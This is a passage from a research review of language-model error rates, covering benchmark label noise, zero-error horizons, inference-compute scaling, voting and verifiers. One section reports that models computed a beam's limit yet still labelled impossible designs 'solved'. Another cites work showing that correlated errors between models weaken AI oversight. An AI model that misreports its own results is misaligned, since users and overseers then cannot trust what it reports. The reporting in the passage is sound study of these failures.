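|---|---|---|---|---|
| UGPhysics (undergraduate) | 82 of 100 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 5 |
| PRISM-Physics (advanced) | 74 of 100 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 3 |
| PHYBench (up to Olympiad level) | 87 of 100 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 4 |
| HLE-Physics (expert questions) | 116 of 202 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 10 |
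| CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) | 49 of 50 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 1 |
| CritPt (research-level) | 54 of 70 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 3 |

Of the 308 apparent errors that the reviewers attributed to a cause, 194 came from a faulty question or answer key, 95 were correct answers that the grading program had rejected, and only 19 (6%) were the model's own errors. On PHYBench, for example, the program gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the key had the equivalent √6P/18.

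The corrected scores may still contain some noise. On PRISM-Physics, the reviewers checked 74 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt and concluded that none of the failures was the model's fault. Yet the model's corrected error rate on that benchmark is 5.4%. The audit used separate runs with different settings, which may explain the discrepancy, but some of the 5.4% could also be remaining grading errors.

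Some of the genuine errors were very consistent. One question asked for the sum of three numbers. The model found all three (48, 16 and 128) but added their reciprocals on each of its four attempts. These questions are much harder than the ones Vendrow and colleagues used, so we can't use them to estimate how often a 2026 model fails a school word problem.

### Software tests that reject correct programs

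Coding benchmarks usually use automated tests instead of an answer key, and those tests can be wrong too. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bug reports from open-source software. A model proposes a fix without seeing the tests, and succeeds if all of them pass. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 and had three experts review each problem to screen out unfair ones.

By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, most often tests that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not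 appear in the problem description.

That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the full set. A perfect programmer who failed all of them would score 83.6%, barely above the best models. The apparent plateau near 80% was therefore weak evidence that the models had stopped improving.

Models can also pass a flawed test for the wrong reasons. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included a parameter that the tests required but the problem description left out. GPT-5.2 apparently remembered it from the software's release notes. All the models that OpenAI probed could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory.

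OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, on which scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after another audit suggested that about 30% of the problems were broken. A model that scored 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken problems. Some of those passing solutions may contain real errors, because 4% to 9% of the problems had tests so incomplete that an unfinished fix could pass.

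### Looking for the first failure

Another way to avoid label noise is to use questions whose answers a program can compute. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, defines a model's zero-error horizon as the largest size n for which it correctly answers every problem of size n or less. For multiplication, the size is the larger of the two numbers. Because the test includes every problem up to a given size, it can't miss rare failures in that range as sampling could.

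GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, had a horizon of 126 for multiplication. It correctly answered all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126, but gave 10,314 instead of 10,414 for 127 × 82. Its horizon was only four digits for parity, the task of deciding whether a binary string has an odd or even number of ones. It answered "odd" for 11000, which has two ones.

These results are for a model that had to answer immediately, without a calculator. A system with a calculator might be able to multiply numbers of any size, although Sato points out that it could still fail by not using it. Even the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering often failed to identify a short string of brackets as unbalanced.

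Sato also tested seven sizes of Qwen2.5, an open family of models from 2024, on all 9,801 products up to 99 × 99.

| Parameters | Wrong answers | Error rate | Zero-error horizon | Range over five wordings of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 4,412 | 45.0% | 0 | 0–10 |
| 1.5 billion | 2,360 | 24.1% | 20 | 10–20 |
| 3 billion | 2,032 | 20.7% | 15 | 9–15 |
| 7 billion | 668 | 6.8% | 22 | 21–22 |
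| 14 billion | 287 | 2.9% | 26 | 26–43 |
| 32 billion | 140 | 1.4% | 33 | 33–46 |
| 72 billion | 141 | 1.4% | 42 | 40–45 |

This is one of the few clear examples of an error rate falling below 10%. Between 7 and 32 billion parameters, the error rate fell almost exactly in inverse proportion to model size, a power law with an exponent of about 1, and then levelled off at 1.4%. A single increase in model size without improvement is weak evidence for an error floor, and 1.4% clearly isn't a floor for language models in general, because GPT-5.2 got all 9,801 products right with the same instructions.

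The kind of error also changed with model size. The share of wrong answers that differed from the right one by a multiple of ten no greater than 100 was 58% in the smallest model and 90% in the largest, which suggests slips in carrying rather than gaps in a memorised table. Such slips are more common with larger numbers, so the horizon can grow even when the total number of errors doesn't change.

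The horizon is sensitive to errors but imprecise, because a single mistake determines it. Rewording the question moved the 14-billion-parameter model's horizon from 26 to 43. A model that has passed every case within its horizon could still fail one of them under a different wording.

### Correct calculations and impossible designs

A model can also do a calculation correctly and then fail to use the result. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave 12 models engineering problems about steel beams and spinning disks. Some of the designs were impossible because the load would collapse the beam or the speed would burst the disk. The models had to label each reply "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not mention that a design might be impossible.

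Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash together rejected 3 of 60 impossible beams, and accepted some whose load was 30% past the point of collapse. Yet when they calculated the limit in a separate question, their typical error was at most 0.014%, about 700 times smaller than a 10% overload. In 27 of the 74 impossible problems that they accepted, they gave the limit in their reply or stated that the design exceeded it, but still reported "solved".

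Part of this may be a fair difference in interpretation. The original beam problems didn't state one assumption about a support, and most of the impossible beams become possible under a different assumption. But when Yang and Wang stated the assumption, Opus 5 still rejected only 4 of 20.

Yang and Wang wrote new designs and asked Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash only whether the stated load or speed was possible. Both models rejected every impossible design and accepted every valid one, although they had accepted some of the same impossible designs when asked for a full answer. An office that uses such a model to fill in calculations could avoid many errors by first asking whether the design is possible.

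Newer models mostly avoided this error. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol each rejected all 70 impossible designs in the main tests, including some only 0.01% over the limit, without rejecting any valid ones. This shows that an error one version of a model makes on nearly every attempt can be absent from the next, though the study can't show whether the improvement came from more compute or from training aimed at the problem.

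### Do larger models become less reliable?

In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues argued in *Nature* that larger language models were becoming less reliable. According to IBM's *Large(r) language models*, the team compared older and newer models from the GPT, Llama and BLOOM families on addition, vocabulary, geography and science questions of varying difficulty. The newer models improved mainly on the questions that people find hard. They still made mistakes on easy ones, so users could not count on them to be right at any level of difficulty. They also often gave wrong answers to questions that earlier models would have avoided, and people checking the answers often accepted the wrong ones.

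Whether a model is "less reliable" depends on how declined questions are counted. Suppose an old model gets 50% of questions right, gets 10% wrong and declines the other 40%, while a new one gets 75% right and 25% wrong. The new model is more accurate but makes two and a half times as many errors. The old one may well be safer to use without checking its answers if a person handles the questions it declines, but the new one is better if declining counts as failing. The finding about declining therefore doesn't mean that larger models know less or are worse at easy questions.

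Later evidence supports only part of the claim. More capable models had lower error rates on the easy questions that Vendrow and colleagues tested, as did more capable Qwen2.5 models on multiplication. Abstention has improved in at least some cases, since the best models in the study of beams and disks declined every impossible problem. The claimed mismatch with human expectations has held up better. For example, a user who knows that GPT-5.2 can write complex simulation code would not expect it to miscount the ones in 11000.

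### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Besides the number of errors, we need to know how much of the error is systematic and how much is random. Hägele and colleagues separate the two by asking a model the same question many times, and they also studied how the proportions change with the length of the model's reasoning. They call the random share of the total error "error-incoherence". They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, mainly on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge.

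The random share was higher on questions that took the models longer. Those questions may simply have been harder, so Hägele and colleagues also split each question's runs at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer runs had a markedly larger random share but were about as accurate, so length is a poor guide to which answers a person should check.

When models were told to reason for longer, accuracy improved, and the random share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. Runs that happened to be long had a different effect, perhaps because the model was repeating itself without making progress. A larger allowance may let a model catch its own mistakes, which Hägele and colleagues suggest but did not test directly.

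In a separate experiment, they trained small models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Both systematic and random error fell as the models got larger, but systematic error fell faster, so most of the remaining error was random. They found the opposite on easy questions with Qwen3, where random error fell faster. Scaling therefore does not always leave mostly the same kind of error.

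Critics objected mainly to the paper's conclusions about advanced AI. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argued that it conflates its technical meaning of "incoherence" with the everyday one. A model that almost never fails can have high error-incoherence if its few failures are random. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, agreed that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy and revised it to make clear that the measure is separate from the overall error rate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* contends that the experiments on reasoning length do not establish the paper's conclusion. These objections do not undermine the measurements, which are the part of the paper that bears on whether retries would help.

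Label noise is a more serious problem for that purpose. Hägele and colleagues assume that the answer keys are correct. If a key is wrong, a good model that gives the right answer every time is marked as making a systematic error. As a model improves, its real errors on easy questions disappear and these false ones remain, so the systematic share of errors rises even if the model has no blind spots. Wrong keys could explain some of the rise they found on easy questions.

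The corrected physics tests allow a rough check with a much stronger model, GPT-5.6-Sol. On the undergraduate questions in UGPhysics, it failed 26 of 328 attempts, and 20 of those failures were on the five questions it never got right. On the harder CMT-Benchmark, it failed 25 of 196 attempts, but only four of those failures were on the one question it never got right. The errors were again more systematic on the easier test, although the numbers are small, the model had tools only on CMT-Benchmark, and a few answer keys may still be wrong. If a perfect checker had picked the best of the four attempts at each question, the error rate would have fallen from 12.8% to 2.0% on CMT-Benchmark, but only from 7.9% to 6.1% on UGPhysics.

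## Experiments with longer reasoning and repeated attempts

A developer can spend more inference compute on a question by letting the model reason for longer or by giving it more attempts. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord (2025) compared published charts of accuracy against the amount of reasoning and found that 100 times as much inference compute typically raises a score from 20% to 80%. This was true of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and of several OpenAI models on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. In the exceptions, scores levelled off below 80% or rose at a different rate.

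With compute on a logarithmic axis, the points lie roughly on a straight line. The line has to bend before it reaches 100%, and Ord presumes that it is the middle of an S-curve. His pattern covers 20% to 80%, so any figure for the compute needed to reach 99.9% is an extrapolation.

### Extrapolating to 99.9%

Suppose that accuracy p is a logistic function of the logarithm of compute C, which is the most common kind of S-curve. The odds of success then grow as a power of compute:

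p/(1 − p) = kC^b.

Going from 20% to 80% accuracy raises the odds of a correct answer from 1/4 to 4, a factor of 16. If that takes 100 times the compute, b is log(16)/log(100), or about 0.602. Going from 80% to 99% raises the odds from 4 to 99, a factor of 24.75, so it takes 24.75^(1/0.602), or about 206, times the compute. Reaching 99.9% takes about 47 times as much compute as reaching 99%. Once errors are rare, the error rate falls towards zero almost exactly as a power law with an exponent of 0.6.

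These multiples depend heavily on the assumed curve. A cumulative normal curve, the S-curve formed by adding up a bell curve, fits the middle equally well. If both curves pass through 20% and 80% at the same points, they stay within half a percentage point of each other between those points, but they imply very different amounts of compute for the later nines.

| Improvement in accuracy | Compute multiple, logistic curve | Compute multiple, normal curve |
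|---|---|---|
| 20% to 80% | 100 | 100 |
| 80% to 99% | 206 | 58 |
| 99% to 99.9% | 47 | 8 |
| 99.9% to 99.99% | 46 | 6 |

Another curve could follow nearly the same path up to 80% and then level off at 98%, in which case no amount of reasoning would reach 99%.

Ord stresses that developers pay for inference compute again with every use. On the logistic curve, an answer that costs one cent at 80% accuracy costs about $2 at 99% and $96 at 99.9%. For a lot of office work, it would be cheaper to buy the 99% answer and pay a person to check it.

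Newer models reach the same performance with less inference compute. According to Ord, o3 needed about a third as much as o1, and GPT-5 about a third as much as o3. If every generation brought the same reduction, three or four generations would offset a factor of 47. He links each reduction to roughly ten times as much reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for correct answers. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone takes about 10,000 times as much training compute of this kind, so on the logistic curve the last factor of 47 in inference compute becomes a factor of about 2,200 in reinforcement-learning compute.

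### Where longer reasoning stops helping

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested much larger amounts of reasoning in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). They gave six models from 2025 and early 2026 between 5 and 30 million tokens per run, depending on the benchmark. The models could submit unlimited answers, and a run generally counted as a success if at least one was right.

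On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the token limit from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points to the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, using 78 times as many tokens added 11.9 points. Both gains are well below the 30 points that a tenfold increase adds in the middle of Ord's curve. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, using over 600 times as many tokens added only 0.3 points. On SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large limit also added 0.3 points.

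These plateaus don't prove that there is an error floor. McFadyen and colleagues warn that a different set-up might make better use of the tokens. Faulty tests may also explain part of the plateau on SWE-Bench Pro, where the models solved 67% of problems on average and OpenAI's audit suggested that about 30% of the problems are broken. But the models rarely stopped because they reached the token limit. On four of the five main benchmarks, over 90% of the runs without feedback ended because the model had submitted essentially the same answer at least three times in a row.

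*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that accuracy rises with inference compute and then levels off, sooner on school mathematics than on hard science questions. However, each point in that comparison is a different model, so it doesn't show what happens when one model reasons for longer.

### When longer reasoning causes errors

More reasoning can also make a model worse at an easy task. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, hid trivial questions among distractions. In one prompt, they wrote "you have an apple and an orange", added irrelevant sentences about probabilities, and asked for the number of fruits. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right when it reasoned little or not at all, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% when it was prompted to reason at length. When the distraction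 was irrelevant code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 varied less on the first version and improved with longer reasoning on the second.

In another experiment, Gema and colleagues let the models decide how long to reason, sampled five answers to each question and ranked them by length. With five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. This is weaker evidence that length causes errors, because a model may reason for longer as a result of an earlier mistake. R1 did not show the same decline when the prompt set the amount of reasoning.

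The harm depends on the task. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. When models predicted students' grades from their habits, longer reasoning led some of them to rely on less useful clues, such as sleep. Showing the models a few examples with correct answers largely fixed this. An office that attaches irrelevant documents to every request should test whether extra reasoning helps before paying for it.

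Two 2026 papers studied models that reach the right answer and then abandon it. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) had open models answer questions about pictures after every step of their reasoning. Stopping at the first correct answer would have raised accuracy by nearly ten points on average. But only someone who already knew the answer would know when to stop, and the method gives credit for lucky guesses that the model later drops. Caldarella and colleagues doubt that guessing explains most of the effect, because models lost a correct answer on 24% of open questions but only 11% of multiple-choice ones, where guessing is easier. Cutting the reasoning short saved tokens but did not prevent these errors.

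*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) reduces the role of luck by asking for the answer several times at each stage of reasoning. Accuracy still fell from its peak by the end of reasoning in all six open models tested, with average losses of 5.6 to 13.4 percentage points. Picking the peak from many noisy estimates somewhat exaggerates these losses, and all six models are small by 2026 standards.

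*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (2026) offers a possible explanation, using a simplified mathematical model in which reasoning is the repeated refinement of an answer. If training leaves a systematic error in the rule for refining answers, each repetition amplifies it. Accuracy then peaks at a certain number of steps and falls after that, and better training raises that number. In this theory, extra inference compute can't make up for inadequate training.

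Few experiments vary the amount of reasoning on tasks where models already succeed more than 95% of the time. *The Price of Thought* (2026) counts invalid outputs on 964 trading tasks. A low level of reasoning raised the share from 0.41% to 1.45% for a GPT model working from numerical data, but lowered it from 4.56% to 2.07% for a Gemini model working from news. The GPT increase is only from 4 failures to 14 and is one of several comparisons, so it may be due to chance. A program can catch invalid outputs, so they matter less for unsupervised deployment than plausible wrong answers do.

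*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports much lower error rates. The open model gpt-oss-20b, at its low reasoning setting, failed only 0.025% of the time on variants of one school word problem. A result from a single setting doesn't show how the error rate changes with longer reasoning. Repeating the measurement at higher settings would show whether longer reasoning removes the remaining failures.

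### Repeated attempts with a perfect checker

Coverage is the share of problems for which at least one of several attempts is correct, which equals the accuracy of a system with a perfect verifier. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how it rises with repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys*. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software problems, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt result at the time was 43%.

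In one of their experiments, failures became rare enough to be relevant to the later nines of reliability. The smaller of two Llama 3 models solved 82.9% of 128 MATH problems at least once in 100 attempts, and 98.4% in 10,000. A hundredfold increase in attempts cut the failure rate about elevenfold, from 17.1% to 1.6%, although 1.6% is only two problems. On school word problems from GSM8K, the larger model matched the answer key at least once in 10,000 attempts on all but one problem, and the key for that problem was wrong, so the apparent error floor was label noise.

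Retries generally helped newer models less in an experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, who divided a fixed number of tokens among ten separate attempts and compared the coverage with that of a single long run. The ten attempts raised average coverage from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. That could mean that their remaining errors are systematic, or just that a tenth of the tokens were too few for a hard problem. The test also had only 12 problems.

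### Why the last failures take so many attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the probability that it fails all k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. Across a set of problems, however, the failure rate often falls only as a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the few problems that a single attempt almost never solves.

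Suppose a set contains just two problems, an easy one that a model solves 50% of the time and a hard one that it solves 1% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) also uses a two-problem example.

| Attempts | Easy problem still unsolved | Hard problem still unsolved | Average failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 99% | 74.5% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 90.4% | 45.3% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 36.6% | 18.3% |
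| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.004% | 0.002% |

After ten attempts, nearly all the remaining failures are on the hard problem, and the average failure rate is just below 50%. Another 990 attempts almost eliminate the failures, so that rate is not an error floor. In a larger set, where the model solves some problems on 0.1% of attempts, fewer on 0.01% and so on, a harder group always remains after the model has solved the previous one. The average failure rate can then follow a power law even though the rate on each problem falls exponentially. Schaeffer and colleagues found both patterns in data from Pythia models on 128 MATH problems.

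They also prove that, for a large number of attempts k, the average failure rate falls as k^(−b) if the density of problems with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) near zero. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the average failure rate is exactly 1/(k + 1), so nine attempts leave 10% of problems unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%. With a smaller b, each tenfold cut in the failure rate takes many more attempts. If every problem's success rate is at least some minimum above zero, the average failure rate eventually falls exponentially. If the model can never solve some of the problems, the average failure rate can't fall below the fraction of problems it can never solve.

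A few hard inputs account for most of the remaining failures, so a slow power law doesn't mean that every input needs thousands of attempts.

Training can raise the success rates on such hard inputs. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (2026) derives this effect in a simplified linear model, and the results of McFadyen and colleagues are consistent with it. Newer models solved harder tasks, and on five of six benchmarks they also succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve at all.

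### What coverage shows

High coverage shows that a model can produce the right answer, but not that anyone can identify it among the attempts. Brown and colleagues point out that with unlimited attempts, any model that gives every possible text some probability would reach 100% coverage. A coverage curve without an error floor is therefore weak evidence that a system is reliable.

Guessing can also inflate coverage. Ten random guesses among four options include the right one 94% of the time, so *INFUSER* (2026) leaves out pure multiple-choice tests. Guessing can inflate coverage on open questions too. Brown and colleagues found that a Pythia model with only 160 million parameters solved 0.27% of MATH problems with one attempt and covered 57% with 10,000. Many of those additional successes were probably lucky guesses. For Llama 3 on GSM8K, however, they read the reasoning behind 105 correct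 answers and judged over 90% of it valid.

Imperfect tests cause a similar problem with software. On 11.3% of SWE-bench Lite problems, the tests sometimes gave different results for the same program. If a faulty program has a 1% chance of passing by luck, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 250 such programs will pass. Brown and colleagues got similar results when they excluded the affected problems, so the inconsistent tests don't explain the rise to 56%.

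Most of the gain can disappear without a perfect checker. The smaller Llama model's coverage of MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from majority voting or a model that scored the answers rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends reporting the quality of a set of candidate answers separately from the accuracy of the whole system, which includes the method for choosing among them.

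Newer models also depend on feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, the models that McFadyen and colleagues tested gained 25.2 percentage points from further submissions if they learned whether each answer was right, but 9.3 points if they didn't. Even the smaller figure overstates what a user would get, because it counts a run as a success if any answer in it was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where models reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

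## Experiments with voting and checking

A system that produces several answers to a question can choose one by taking a vote or by running a verifier on each answer. Voting works best when the model's errors are random, and one 2025 experiment came close to meeting that condition.

### A million steps without an error

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2^20 − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. Leading models of 2025 could usually write out a full solution for five or six disks (at most 63 moves) and almost never for many more. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle perfectly with GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model that doesn't reason at length before it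 answers. Their system works as follows:

1. Each call to the model covers a single move. The prompt contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model replies with the next move and the position that results from it, and the system passes that position to the next call.
2. The system repeats each call until one answer has k more votes than any other. Meyerson and colleagues used k = 3.
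3. It throws away any reply that is longer than 750 tokens or breaks the required format, and asks again.

The last rule exists because long replies were a sign of confusion. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long reply, the model missed that disk 1 was on top of disk 2, found three legal moves instead of one, and repeated the same reasoning until it hit the length limit.

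The effect of the voting rule is easy to calculate. Suppose each reply is right with probability p, and make the pessimistic assumption that all the wrong replies agree with each other. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If we swap every right vote for a wrong one and vice versa, we get a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and it is less likely by a factor of ((1 − p)/p)^k. The vote therefore picks the right answer with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k), and a task of s steps comes out with no errors with probability

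(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)^(−s).

At p = 0.99 and 1,048,575 steps, k = 3 gives a 34% chance of a perfect solution and k = 4 gives 99%. The average number of votes per step rises only from about 3.1 to 4.1. At p = 0.999, which is closer to the error rate Meyerson and colleagues measured, k = 3 gives 99.9%.

This voting scheme reduces errors much more per unit of compute than anything in the previous sections. Under a power law, every extra nine of reliability multiplies the compute required. With voting, raising k by one adds about one vote per step, and at p = 0.99 it cuts the error rate on each step about 99-fold, or nearly two nines.

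This depends on splitting the task into single moves. If each call had to produce 1,000 moves at 99% accuracy per move, only about one reply in 23,000 would be entirely correct, so the system would almost never get two matching correct replies.

The formula assumes that errors are independent between votes. To test this, Meyerson and colleagues ran 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice with GPT-4.1-mini and found no step that was wrong both times. This result is encouraging, but the test was not very sensitive. With an error rate of one in 1,000, each run would contain about ten errors, and if one in ten recurred, a test of this size would still produce no repeats about a third of the time.

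Some errors in the full run were correlated, meaning that two attempts failed on the same step more often than chance predicts. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two steps at most. Meyerson and colleagues found many more such steps when they counted long replies as votes and repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding both kinds of reply reduced the number.

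Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and on this step the model often read one list from the wrong end. It treated disk 14 as the top disk on a peg where the top disk was really disk 2, so it moved disk 13 there. The wrong replies gave two different positions after the move, and the system counted them as separate answers, which made it easier for the right answer to get ahead. The right answer won, and its lead kept growing when Meyerson and colleagues drew extra votes afterwards.

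Few office tasks meet the conditions of this experiment. The prompt supplied the strategy. Each step had exactly one right answer, so a program could tell whether two replies matched. The right answer was also the model's most likely one at every step, including step 10,241. As Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, a few lines of ordinary code can also solve the puzzle, so the experiment tests whether a model can reliably carry out a known procedure.

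In another version, the model had to find the steps itself. It split a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, split those again, and chose each split and each answer by vote. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem that multiplied two five-digit numbers and 95% of those that multiplied two six-digit numbers. This version removes the first condition but keeps the other two, since a product still has one right answer.

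### When voting makes errors worse

The same formula describes how voting affects a systematic error, if we assume the model answers correctly with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer.

| Right on a single attempt | Right after voting with k = 3 | Right after voting with k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 77% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 23% | 2% |
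| 10% | 0.1% | practically 0 |

Voting pushes the result on each input towards the answer the model gives most often. Where that answer is wrong, more votes make an error more likely. The share of inputs whose most common answer is wrong is therefore an error floor for voting. If the most common answer had been wrong on one step in 10,000 in the million-step puzzle, the solution would have contained about 100 errors however large k was.

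Polling different models, which might not make the same mistakes, has had disappointing results. On multiple-choice questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

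The same pattern appears outside law. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a general-knowledge test with four options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a test that mostly has ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so some agreement above chance is expected. Wrong answers also matched more often when both models were more accurate, even after allowing for models that shared a developer or had similar sizes. This finding matters more for the later nines of reliability than the overall rates of agreement do.

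In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. If the trend continues, each generation of models will make fewer errors, but a second model will catch a smaller share of them.

Label noise could explain part of this trend, since models that all give the same correct answer appear to share an error if the answer key is wrong. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked this for 15 small models that estimated rough quantities. The models erred on the same questions and in the same direction. After the influence of extreme cases was limited, the correlation between pairs of models was about 0.65, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. Removing the 5.5% of questions with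 suspect keys barely changed the errors, so label noise was not the main cause. But small models make many errors of their own, so a few wrong keys matter much less for them than for a model that is right 95% of the time.

The most relevant recent result comes from *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), in which GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judged which of two replies was better, on 400 pairs from the RewardBench test. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 98% of the time. It was right 93.3% of the time, so voting cut the error rate from about 8% to 6.7% instead of to 2%. The gain was this small because the models' errors were correlated (0.56), even though the models come from three different companies.

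However, wrong labels on about 4.6% of the pairs would produce the same correlation even if the judges' own errors were independent. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation, but they report that test for a group of weaker open models that were already wrong on more than a third of the pairs. These figures therefore don't show how much of the frontier models' shared error comes from the models rather than from wrong labels.

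Adding weaker models to a vote brings in more independent opinions, but also more mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that a majority vote of six frontier judges was 90.0% accurate. Adding five small open models raised accuracy to 91.5%, which was still below the 93.3% from a vote of just the best three.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reached a similar conclusion from 455 groups of three models. On average, a majority vote scored ten percentage points lower than the group's best model on a hard test and two points lower on an easier mixture. Groups of models with similar accuracy did better. On the hard test, three such models beat three samples from the single best model by an average of 2.7 points.

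Average correlations don't determine how well a group of models can do. Suppose three models each miss 100 of 1,000 questions, and every pair of models has 20 misses in common. If those 20 are the same questions for every pair, all three models miss them, and no way of choosing among their answers can exceed 98% accuracy. If each pair shares a completely different 20, at least one model is right on every question, even though the correlations are the same. Chen therefore recommends directly measuring how often all the models are wrong at once, since no vote or other method that picks one of their answers can have a lower error rate.

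For 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, that floor was 5.2% on the mathematics test MATH-500, because all 67 missed the same 17 of 330 questions. This result does not establish a floor for current models, because the best single model in Chen's test scored only 83.6%, well below the leaders on Vals AI's version of the same benchmark. Grading, settings or wrong answer keys probably account for some of the shared failures.

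Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests can hide weaknesses that all the models share. Chen gave 52 models 130 hard science questions with four options each, and for every question at least one model chose the right answer. When the models had to answer 79 of those questions without seeing the options, every model got the same 10 wrong.

Correlated errors are harder to interpret in forecasts of real events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. But when an unlikely event happens, all well-informed forecasters are wrong together, so some of that correlation would exist even if they had no blind spots.

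### Verifiers that accept wrong answers

Unlike a majority vote, a verifier can pick out a correct answer that appears in only a minority of samples, but it sometimes accepts wrong answers.

Suppose a model's output is right with probability p. The verifier accepts a right output with probability t and a wrong one with probability f. Among the outputs it accepts, the share that are wrong is

f(1 − p) / (tp + f(1 − p)).

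The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. If the system keeps trying until the verifier accepts an output, that output is wrong with the same probability whether it was the first attempt or the fiftieth. This probability is an error floor that only a better model or verifier can lower.

In this example, the unsteady invoice model from the first section, which fails on a random 10% of attempts, has a verifier that accepts every correct output and 10% of the wrong ones.

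| Attempts allowed | Right output accepted | Wrong output accepted | Nothing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90.0% | 1.00% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 98.1% | 1.09% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 1.10% | 0.07% |
| Unlimited | 98.9% | 1.10% | 0% |

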